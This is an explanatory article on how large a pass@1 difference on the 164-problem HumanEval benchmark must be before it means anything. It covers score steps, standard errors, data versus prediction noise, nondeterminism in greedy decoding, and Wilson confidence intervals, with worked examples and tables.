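# How large a pass@1 difference must be on a small coding benchmark

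## What a pass@1 score on 164 problems is made of

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems for measuring how well a language model writes code. OpenAI released it in July 2021 with Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which one program from the model passes all the tests. Developers and researchers quote pass@1 to argue that one model or method beats another, often by a few percentage points, which is a handful of the 164 problems.

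### From a problem to a pass or a fail

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that OpenAI's staff wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to existing exercises. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. The new problems test language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some are about as hard as an easy software interview question.

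OpenAI's dataset card on Hugging Face lists five fields for each problem: an identifier, a prompt, a reference solution, the tests, and the name of the function that the tests call. The model receives only the prompt, which consists of a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring that describes in English what the function should do. The model must write the rest of the function. In the example on Inspect Evals' *HumanEval* page, the function takes a list of numbers and a threshold and must return whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. The docstring includes two sample calls, one that returns False and one that returns True.

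The tests then call the finished function with known inputs and check its output. Chen and colleagues give an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105. Four problems that check the function against random inputs raise this average. OpenAI's *human eval*, the official software for running the tests, labels each program "passed", "timed out" or "failed". Only a program that passes every test scores, so one that gets a single test wrong receives the same zero as one that does not run at all.

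Running a model's code is a better check than the older practice of comparing its text with a reference solution, because two programs can look nothing alike and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a common measure of text similarity. A faulty program can still pass if the tests aren't thorough. The computer can also affect the score slightly. OpenAI warns that correct programs can fail when memory runs short, and Liu and colleagues similarly warn users of EvalPlus, their testing toolkit, about time limits on slow or overloaded machines.

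### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, puts frontier models at or above 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, a larger collection of short Python tasks from Google. A model at 95% fails about eight HumanEval problems, and the review attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset. Newer benchmarks have replaced HumanEval for the strongest models. The table of recent releases in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, but no HumanEval scores for either model.

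HumanEval still has room to show improvement where scores are well below the ceiling, so it can be used to test a small model, a fine-tuned variant of one, or a new decoding method (a way of choosing each next word). Researchers also still use it to compare ways of organising code generation. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that ran all 164 problems through twelve combinations of model and generation set-up, producing 1,968 programs. The stated reason for choosing HumanEval was that its specification, evaluation criteria and execution environment are all fixed. Testing is also quick, taking a few seconds for one answer per problem, according to EvalPlus.

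### One answer per problem, or many

The simplest way to get a pass@1 score is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one). Users normally request this by setting the "temperature", the amount of randomness, to zero. In one run, the model answers each problem once, and pass@1 is the number of problems it solves divided by 164. The EvalPlus documentation shows a score of 0.8841463414634146 for a greedy run of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. That is just 145 solved problems divided by 164.

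Alternatively, the model can pick its tokens with some randomness and answer each problem several times. Each problem then has a probability of being solved instead of a single pass or fail. For three HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print, the largest Codex model's probabilities of producing a passing program were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often at least one of k attempts would pass, a measure they call pass@k. Generating exactly k programs per problem and looking for a success gives a very noisy answer. They therefore generated a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and computed for each problem

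pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random choice of k contains no success, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one.

Suppose two of five programs pass. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failing programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. Chen and colleagues show that calculating it from the observed success rate of 0.4, as 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, gives a biased estimate. That formula is for draws in which the same failing program can be picked twice.

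With k = 1, C(n−c, 1) is n−c and C(n, 1) is n, so the formula becomes 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n, the share of a problem's n programs that passed. The benchmark score is the average of c/n over the 164 problems. With n = 1, this is the number of solved problems divided by 164.

So pass@1 can refer to either of two procedures, and they can give different scores. Liu and colleagues ran both on the same models, marking the greedy version with an asterisk. For the sampled version, they drew 200 programs per problem, at four temperatures for most models, and reported the best result. CodeLlama-34B, an open model from Meta, scored 51.8% greedy and 52.0% sampled. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, a fine-tuned relative, and ChatGPT both scored 73.2% greedy, solving 120 problems each. With sampling, ChatGPT scored 69.4% and WizardCoder-CodeLlama 61.6%, a difference of 7.8 points, although these two figures come from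 different temperatures. Before comparing two pass@1 scores, a reader should check that both come from the same procedure.

### The score step

A single run solves a whole number of problems, so the smallest possible difference between two single-run scores, the score step, is one divided by the number of problems. On HumanEval, the score step is 1/164, or 0.61 percentage points. For example, solving 140 problems gives a score of 85.4%, and solving 141 gives 86.0%.

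A score from a single run must equal a whole number of problems out of 164, which gives a quick check on published scores. Codex scored 28.8%, but 47 problems would be 28.7% and 48 would be 29.3%, so the figure cannot come from one run. Chen and colleagues averaged over many samples. A score that passes the check may still be an average, because about one in six percentages with one decimal place matches some whole number of problems out of 164.

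Other benchmarks have other steps:

- MBPP+, the EvalPlus edition of MBPP with many more tests, has 378 problems and a step of 0.26 points. It had 399 until the maintainers removed tasks with faulty tests. They told users to expect scores about four points higher after that update, which also improved the checking of answers, so scores from the two editions do not belong in one comparison.
- SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real issues from GitHub projects. SWE-bench gives its size as 500 tasks, for a step of 0.20 points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations use only 484 of them. A model that solves 350 tasks scores 70.0% out of 500 and 72.3% out of 484.
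- Terminal-Bench is smaller and has been shrinking. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 with 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced these with 74. For version 4.0 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench dropped eight, among them two that all the latest models solved every time, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page gives the remaining total as 66. The step is now 1.5 points.

*Beyond Passing Tests* lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Gemini 4 Argon at 57.4%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the half-point difference is a third of one task. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, so if both cover the full set, they must be averages over repeated attempts.

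Averaging over several samples per problem lets the score change in smaller steps. With 200 samples for each HumanEval problem, there are 32,800 programs, and the score can move by as little as 0.003 percentage points. But there are still only 164 problems, and smaller steps are not enough by themselves to show which model is better. That depends on the statistical resolution, which is how large a gap must be before chance stops being a good explanation for it, and which spans many score steps.

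### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model solves half of HumanEval. Another 164 problems of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different share, because some would have suited the model better and others worse. The **standard error** is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates, here the share the model would solve across all problems of that kind. For a single run the formula is √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the share solved and N the number of problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that the standard error of a single model's HumanEval score is about 4 points at p = 0.5, which is more than six score steps.

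A comparison of two models starts from the **null hypothesis** that the models are equally good and the gap between their scores is luck. The **p-value** is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. When it is small, luck is a poor explanation. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so two equally good models will still produce a significant gap in up to one comparison out of twenty. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equally good, it cannot be the probability that they are, although people often read it that way.

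In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, with each model's right answers scattered at random over the questions. The number of right answers typically varies by about 5 from one set of questions to another. A lead of two questions is therefore no reason to prefer B, even if each model would always give the same answers to the same questions.

To convert a gap to a p-value, one can divide the gap by its standard error. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.32, and a ratio of 1.96 to 0.05. Wang considers this shortcut sound for benchmarks with more than about 100 problems, which includes HumanEval but not Terminal-Bench 4.0.

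A **confidence interval** is a range around a score. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or from about 42% to 58% for the model that solved half of HumanEval. The 95% means that if one repeated the evaluation many times, each time with fresh problems, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.

When two models both score near 50% and we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 6 points. The difference must then be about 11 points, or eighteen HumanEval problems, to be significant. Wang shows that comparing the models problem by problem reduces this threshold to about 8 points for typical pairs. Also averaging over repeated samples reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, which is still more than three problems.

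Results from real models are similar. In *Eval-Arena*, Wang et al. compared thousands of pairs of models on a range of benchmarks. On HumanEval, the smallest significant gap was 4.9 points (eight problems), and the largest gap that was not significant was 9.8 points (sixteen problems). Size alone did not determine whether a gap in this range was significant.

A larger benchmark helps, but less than its score step suggests:

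| Benchmark | Problems | Score step (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) | Standard error in score steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.52 | 6.2 | 4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 | 3.9 | 6 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 11 |

The score step shrinks in proportion to the number of problems, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number. With four times as many problems, the step is a quarter as large and the standard error is half as large. It is therefore easier to report a meaningless difference on a large benchmark.

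### Two models, six problems apart

In an invented example, models A and B each do one greedy run on HumanEval. A solves 140 of the 164 problems (85.4%) and B solves 134 (81.7%), so the gap is six problems, or 3.7 points.

Those totals can come about in many ways, and two of them are enough here:

| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 125 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
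| Case 2 | 134 | 6 | 0 | 24 |

A problem is discordant if exactly one of the two models solves it. Case 1 has 24 discordant problems, of which A solves 15 and B solves nine. Case 2 has six, and A solves all of them. A's net lead is six problems in both cases. A paired test, which compares the models problem by problem, treats the two cases as different evidence, but someone who has only the two published percentages cannot tell which case they are looking at.

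## What a single greedy run leaves unmeasured

The tables for models A and B describe one greedy run each. A's lead of six problems could have been different if OpenAI's staff had written 164 other problems, or if the models had written different programs for the existing ones. Variation from the choice of problems is **data noise**, and variation in a model's answers to the same problems is **prediction noise**. Greedy decoding should in theory remove prediction noise, but in practice it removes only part of it, and it does not reduce data noise.

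### Splitting the variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a model's score on problem i as s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that problem over infinitely many attempts, and ε_i is the random deviation of one attempt from that average, with mean zero. With pass-or-fail grades, x_i is the probability that the model solves the problem in one attempt.

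The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For one attempt at one randomly drawn problem, a standard result called the law of total variance gives

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

where σ_i² is the variance of ε_i and E stands for the average over problems. Dividing by N, the number of problems, gives the variance of the benchmark score, and the square root of that is the standard error. Wang writes the same split as Var_{x,ε}[A] = Var_x[E_ε[A]] + E_x[Var_ε[A]]. In this version A is the model's grade, x is the problem and ε is the random seed behind the answer.

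For pass-or-fail grades, the split is easy to check by hand. If problem i has success probability p_i, one attempt at it has variance p_i(1−p_i). Averaging over problems gives the prediction variance, which is p̄ minus the average of p_i², where p̄ is the average of the p_i. The data variance is the average of p_i² minus p̄². Adding the two cancels the p_i² terms and leaves p̄(1−p̄), which is the p(1−p) in the standard-error formula for a single run.

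The three HumanEval problems that the largest Codex model solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 can serve as a tiny benchmark. The average success probability is 0.358 and the total variance is 0.230, of which 0.151 is data variance and 0.079 is prediction variance. Most of the prediction variance comes from the problem at 0.17, and almost none comes from the one at 0.005 because the model fails it nearly every time.

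The total variance depends only on the average p̄, so very different models can have the same total variance. Suppose Wang's two models, with 50 and 52 right answers to 100 true-or-false questions, are both deterministic. Every p_i is then 0 or 1, so the prediction variance is zero and the data variance of 0.25 accounts for the whole standard error of 5 points.

Now suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Every p_i is 0.5, so the data variance is zero and the prediction variance is 0.25. This model also scores about 50 with a standard error of 5 points, but its score changes between reruns and doesn't depend on which questions the test contains. A single run can't distinguish it from a deterministic model that answers half the questions correctly.

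### What one run can estimate

The 164 passes and fails of a single run are enough to estimate the total variance of the score, but not how much of it is data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, and how much is variation between runs. If greedy decoding always gave the same answers, all of the variance would be data noise, and an interval calculated from the 164 outcomes would measure exactly that. One run can't show how much the score varies between runs, because it has only one answer to each problem. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise state that single runs are enough for an interval about new problems, but that separating the two components takes at least two runs.

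A score from a single run can have an error bar, and the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs is only part of the uncertainty. If it were the whole, Wang's two deterministic models would have error bars of zero. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0 for using only prediction noise in its confidence intervals. Wang raises the same problem with training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds. Two curves can stay apart over many training steps, but every point on them comes from the same problems, so the separation gives no information about data noise.

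When a paper reports only "85.4%", a reader who knows that the score comes from one run on 164 problems can still work out a rough interval for data noise, since the formula needs only the share solved and the number of problems. But the reader cannot work out the run-to-run variation from the percentage alone.

Zhou and colleagues measured the split between data variance and prediction noise on code by giving 16 models 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, at a temperature of 0.3. Data variance made up about 74% of the variance of a single answer for the median model, with a range of 59% to 95% across models. On average, the five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. They warn that prediction noise depends directly on the temperature, so these shares don't carry over to the higher temperatures common in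 pass@k work.

### Are the 164 problems a sample of anything?

Data noise only makes sense if the benchmark could have contained other problems. Miller assumes that the questions come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Nobody drew the HumanEval problems at random from a larger population, so a sceptic can object to the concept of data noise.

People quote a HumanEval score as evidence of how well a model writes code in general, and such a claim has to allow for the luck of which problems were included. One version of the objection is that only these 164 problems matter, so it is enough to measure variation in the answers. Wang accepts this for a driving theory test with published questions, and for famous open problems such as P versus NP, where a solution is valuable in itself. It doesn't apply to HumanEval, because the reference solutions are public and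 nobody needs a model to write those 164 functions.

The other version of this argument is that hand-written problems are not a random sample, so a formula for random samples doesn't apply. The premise is true, and Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own benchmark, which uses the most recent LeetCode problems. They call treating those problems as a sample from a larger population "an idealisation", and report results with and without that assumption.

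Without random sampling, the standard error depends on a model of how the problems were produced. It estimates how far the score would move if another team wrote 164 problems in the same way. The estimate can be too high if the authors deliberately balanced the topics, because two such sets would differ less than two random draws. It can be too low if many problems are variations on one idea. In Miller's example from DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. No formula will reveal whole areas of programming that a benchmark leaves out. These limitations are good reasons to treat the interval as approximate, but they don't justify comparing two bare scores, which amounts to setting data noise to zero.

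Zhou and colleagues tried treating all 495 answers from a model (99 problems, five runs) as independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for claims about those 99 problems alone. The correct interval for new problems is therefore about four times as wide as the correct interval for the 99 problems.

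For models A and B, the possible conclusions look like this:

| Claim | What could have come out differently | Noise to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| In these two runs, A solved six more of the 164 problems than B | Nothing | None |
| Over repeated runs, A solves more of these 164 problems than B | The answers | Prediction noise |
| A solves more problems of this kind than B | The problems and the answers | Total noise |

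Someone who accepts the objection can keep the claim about the two runs, which is a plain count. They can also keep the claim about repeated runs, but it needs more evidence than one run per model unless both models are deterministic. They have to give up any claim about other problems, including "A is the better programmer" and "the new training method helps."

### Why a lower temperature does not remove the noise

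Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of prediction noise (under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!") and supports the advice with two small calculations.

Suppose a model answers each question on a true-or-false test with a single token, and at temperature 1 its probability p of being right is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 across questions. The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the data variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The prediction variance is the average of p − p², or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so every p above 1/2 becomes 1 and every p below 1/2 becomes 0. Half the questions are then certain passes and half certain fails, which gives a data variance of 1/4.

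In Miller's other example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Three quarters of them are above 1/2, so lowering the temperature to 0 changes the quantity being measured and raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

| Success probabilities at temperature 1 | Temperature | Average score | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
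| Even between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Even between 1/3 and 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| Even between 1/3 and 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

In the first example the total variance stays at 1/4, so a single run is equally noisy at either temperature. The temperature matters when runs are repeated, because averaging over repeated answers removes prediction noise but not data noise. On a benchmark of 164 problems, enough repeats could reduce the standard error at temperature 1 from 3.9 points to 2.3, while at temperature 0 it would stay at 3.9 regardless of the number of repeats.

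Because a program is more than one token long, taking the most probable token at every step can lead to an answer that the model rarely gives when it samples. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, show a school mathematics question that Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered correctly with greedy decoding and got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't always round each probability to the nearer of 0 and 1. Miller's conclusion about variance still holds, because if a model gives the same answer every time, each p_i is 0 or 1 and all the variance is data variance.

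Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a real benchmark that tests code understanding, agree with this. Wang compared pairs of models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Data noise was larger than prediction noise at 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, but the total was about the same. Across benchmarks, Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. The 74% share of data variance in Zhou and colleagues' results is compatible with this finding because it describes one model's score at a low temperature, whereas Wang looks at differences between two models. The same problems tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the data noise.

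### Why greedy output changes from run to run

Many researchers take it for granted that greedy decoding is repeatable. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) states that it "is deterministic, requiring only a single run", and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also describes the output at temperature 0 as deterministic. On paper this is right: the same prompt and the same model give the same probabilities, and the most probable token is the same each time. On a real server, the probabilities themselves shift slightly. It happens in these steps:

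1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.
2. To score the candidates for the next token, a language model adds up very many such numbers. The programs that do this on a graphics processor (GPU) are called kernels, and they split long sums into pieces that the processor works on at the same time.
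3. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch. For speed, kernels may split the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and so the last digits of the scores.
4. Usually this has no effect, because one token is well ahead. When two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digits can swap them.
5. The model continues from whichever token it picked, so everything after a swap can be different.

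Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a swap in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged at that word.

Using a different type of GPU, or four GPUs instead of two, can also change the order of addition. How much the order matters depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has only 7 fraction bits, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32.

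The cause is disputed. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that a GPU's parallel threads carry out the additions in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) objects that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits each time. According to this account, a server that received the same set of requests would return the same answers, but the load from other users varies and sets the batch size, and no individual user can see or control it. Under either explanation, two greedy runs through a busy online service can differ even if the user changes nothing.

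Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

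### How often the grade changes

A difference in the generated text affects pass@1 only if it turns a pass into a fail or the reverse. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each HumanEval problem to ChatGPT five times and compared the five programs' outputs on the tests. For 30 problems (18.29%) at temperature 0, and 78 at the default temperature of 1, there was no test on which all five programs agreed. This measure counts disagreement rather than passes and fails, so it includes problems where all five programs failed in different ways. They also reviewed 76 papers on code generation and found that only 21.1% took this kind of variation into account.

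More recently, Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores directly. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of their benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems in three levels of difficulty. In BF16, the standard deviation of the score across set-ups was 0.4 to 1.4 points for the two ordinary models and 1.2 to 2.3 points for the two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In FP32, it never exceeded 0.8 points.

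The same paper's headline figure, a variation of up to 9%, is the standard deviation for one reasoning model on a mathematics contest with 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the variation amounts to fewer than three problems.

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks, including all 164 HumanEval problems, using one GPU and greedy decoding. Restarting the server changed 24.56% of the output texts but only 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.00% of the texts and 1.72% of the grades. On HumanEval, reordering changed between 0.41% and 1.42% of the grades, or roughly one or two problems.

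That is small compared with data noise, which gives Model A's score of 140 out of 164 a standard error of about four and a half problems. A rerun would probably not erase a lead of six problems, but it could erase a lead of one or two. Reruns may change scores more for models that write longer answers. In Rane's experiment, grades changed most often on a set of mathematics problems with long derivations, where a swapped token has more chances to alter the result.

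An unchanged score doesn't show that the answers are unchanged. When Rane stored the model's working record of earlier tokens in a less precise 8-bit format, 124 grades changed from one reference run. Of these, 63 went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so the overall score hardly moved. The text of an answer can also vary without its grade changing. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code at temperature 0, all correct.

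Greedy decoding can be made repeatable. With the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, Rane's restarts and reorderings reproduced all 3,380 texts exactly. But *Vosti* (2026) reports that this mode and a similar one in SGLang, a rival program, still produced mismatches in the token scores when the server varied how it processed a request. Such mismatches don't always change the chosen token, which may be why Rane saw no effect.

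Making runs repeatable also slows the model down. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal delay per token for existing deterministic modes, and 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own design. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and checking and seldom for serving real users. Someone who tests a model through a company's online service usually can't switch such a mode on. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that even at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic".

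Even perfect repeatability would hold only for one exact model and set-up, which is why Wang calls a low temperature or a fixed random seed a brittle way to control noise. A slightly different prompt format or a few more training steps can tip near-ties between tokens the other way, and a researcher who compares a model with its fine-tuned version has changed far more than the batch size. Some of the problems that only one version solves will be accidents of these near-ties, and repeating the same greedy run will never reveal them.

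### Greedy scores and sampled averages

Some models don't offer greedy decoding. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0 while reasoning is on. A single run of such a model is one random draw. Its expected score is the average over many sampled runs, which can be far from a greedy score.

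Song and colleagues measured how far on HumanEval. They ran seven models once with greedy decoding and 128 times at temperature 1:

| Model | Greedy score (%) | Average of 128 sampled runs (%) | Difference (points) | Standard deviation of sampled runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 5.5 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7 | 48.2 | 19.5 | 4.68 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 64.6 | 49.3 | 15.3 | 4.08 |
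| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 | 31.8 | 26.7 | 3.62 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 55.5 | 36.4 | 19.1 | 4.92 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 48.2 | 35.7 | 12.5 | 4.86 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 11.9 | 2.52 |

Every model scored higher with greedy decoding than with sampling, but the margin varied enough to change the ranking. Llama-3-8B leads Yi-1.5-6B by 10.3 points, or 17 problems, with greedy decoding, but trails it by 3.9 points on the sampled averages. A significance test would not resolve this, because a greedy score measures whether the single answer a user gets at temperature 0 works, while a sampled average measures how often answers work at the chosen temperature.

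The averages in the table are more trustworthy than the standard deviations. If a model's answers to different problems vary independently, the standard deviation of a single-run HumanEval score is at most 3.9 points, which it reaches when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Four of the seven standard deviations exceed this limit. Something in those runs must have affected many problems at once, so the figures don't measure prediction noise alone.

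Greedy decoding's large advantage also comes partly from the settings. Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no restriction on unlikely tokens, and most of their models were small. Liu and colleagues used the best of several temperatures and found almost no difference between greedy decoding and sampling for CodeLlama-34B. Therefore, no fixed correction converts between greedy and sampled scores.

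Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. If there is only enough computing power for one greedy run, they recommend doing the arithmetic in FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time of BF16.

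## Putting an interval around one published score

A reader who has only a published percentage can still put an interval around it. On HumanEval, the standard error √(p(1−p)/N) is 3.9 points for a model that solves 50% of the problems, 2.8 points at 85%, and 1.7 points at 95%.

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the score ±1.96 standard errors. Model A solved 140 of 164 problems, so its interval runs from 80.0% to 90.8%. Model B solved 134, so its interval runs from 75.8% to 87.6%. These intervals allow for both data noise and prediction noise.

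### Where the usual interval goes wrong

The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. According to the central limit theorem, an average of many independent results approximately follows that curve. The approximation gets worse when the benchmark has few problems or the score is close to 0% or 100%.

Suppose a model's true score is 95%, but on a lucky set of problems it solves 160 out of 164, or 97.6%. The formula gives a standard error of only 1.2 points for this score, so the interval runs from 95.2% to 99.9% and misses the true value. A model this good solves 160 or more about 8% of the time, but a 95% interval should miss on that side only about 2.5% of the time. Unlucky sets cause misses less than 1% of the time, because a low score produces a wider interval.

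The share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value is its **coverage**. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the coverage of the usual 95% interval is often below 95% and can change sharply with small changes in the true rate. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. These jumps occur because the number of successes must be a whole number, so a tiny change in the true rate can put that rate outside the interval for one of the likelier results.

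Textbooks often allow the usual interval if one expects at least five successes and five failures. Brown and colleagues found that this rule does little to prevent poor coverage. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, one expects 20 of each, but the coverage is only 91.9%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under conditions meant to resemble language-model benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of pass-or-fail results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the whole experiment five times. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the right one.

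On benchmarks with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should have. Coverage was even lower on smaller benchmarks.

The bootstrap did badly too. It draws thousands of new sets of results at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score for each set. The middle 95% of these scores is the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws, so too few redraws don't explain the poor coverage. Because the bootstrap can only reuse observed results, if a model passes every problem, every redraw is also perfect and the interval has no width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages because the central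 limit theorem already gives the standard error when there are many questions.

### Are 164 problems enough?

Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the usual method is good enough when its assumptions hold. They argue that better intervals are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large benchmarks, so nobody needs to work out whether a benchmark is large enough for the usual method. They deliberately avoid naming a number of questions at which that method becomes safe.

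The title of their paper does warn against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", which would include HumanEval, whereas by Wang's rule of about 100 problems HumanEval is large enough. For a single score on 164 problems, the binomial distribution gives the coverage exactly, and the answer depends on how good the model is:

| True score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the Wilson 95% interval |
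|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 85% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% |
| 98% | 84% | 95% |

The usual interval is fine for a small model that solves half of HumanEval, but not for frontier models, which now score 95% or more.

### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, in the last column, dates from 1927. It consists of every true score θ that would make the observed score p unsurprising:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1−θ)/N)

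The usual interval calculates one standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method calculates a separate one for each candidate θ, so a lucky score can't shrink its own error bar. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/N) × √(p(1−p)/N + z²/4N²)

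For model A, p is 0.854 and N is 164, so the interval has a centre of 84.6% and a half-width of 5.4 points, and runs from 79.1% to 90.0%. Both ends fit the definition. If the true score were 79.1%, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and A's 85.4% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true score were 90.0%, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and 85.4% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval therefore extends further below A's score than above it.

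| Problems solved | Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 (model B) | 81.7% | 75.8–87.6% | 75.1–86.9% |
| 140 (model A) | 85.4% | 80.0–90.8% | 79.1–90.0% |
| 156 | 95.1% | 91.8–98.4% | 90.7–97.5% |
| 164 | 100% | 100–100% | 97.7–100% |

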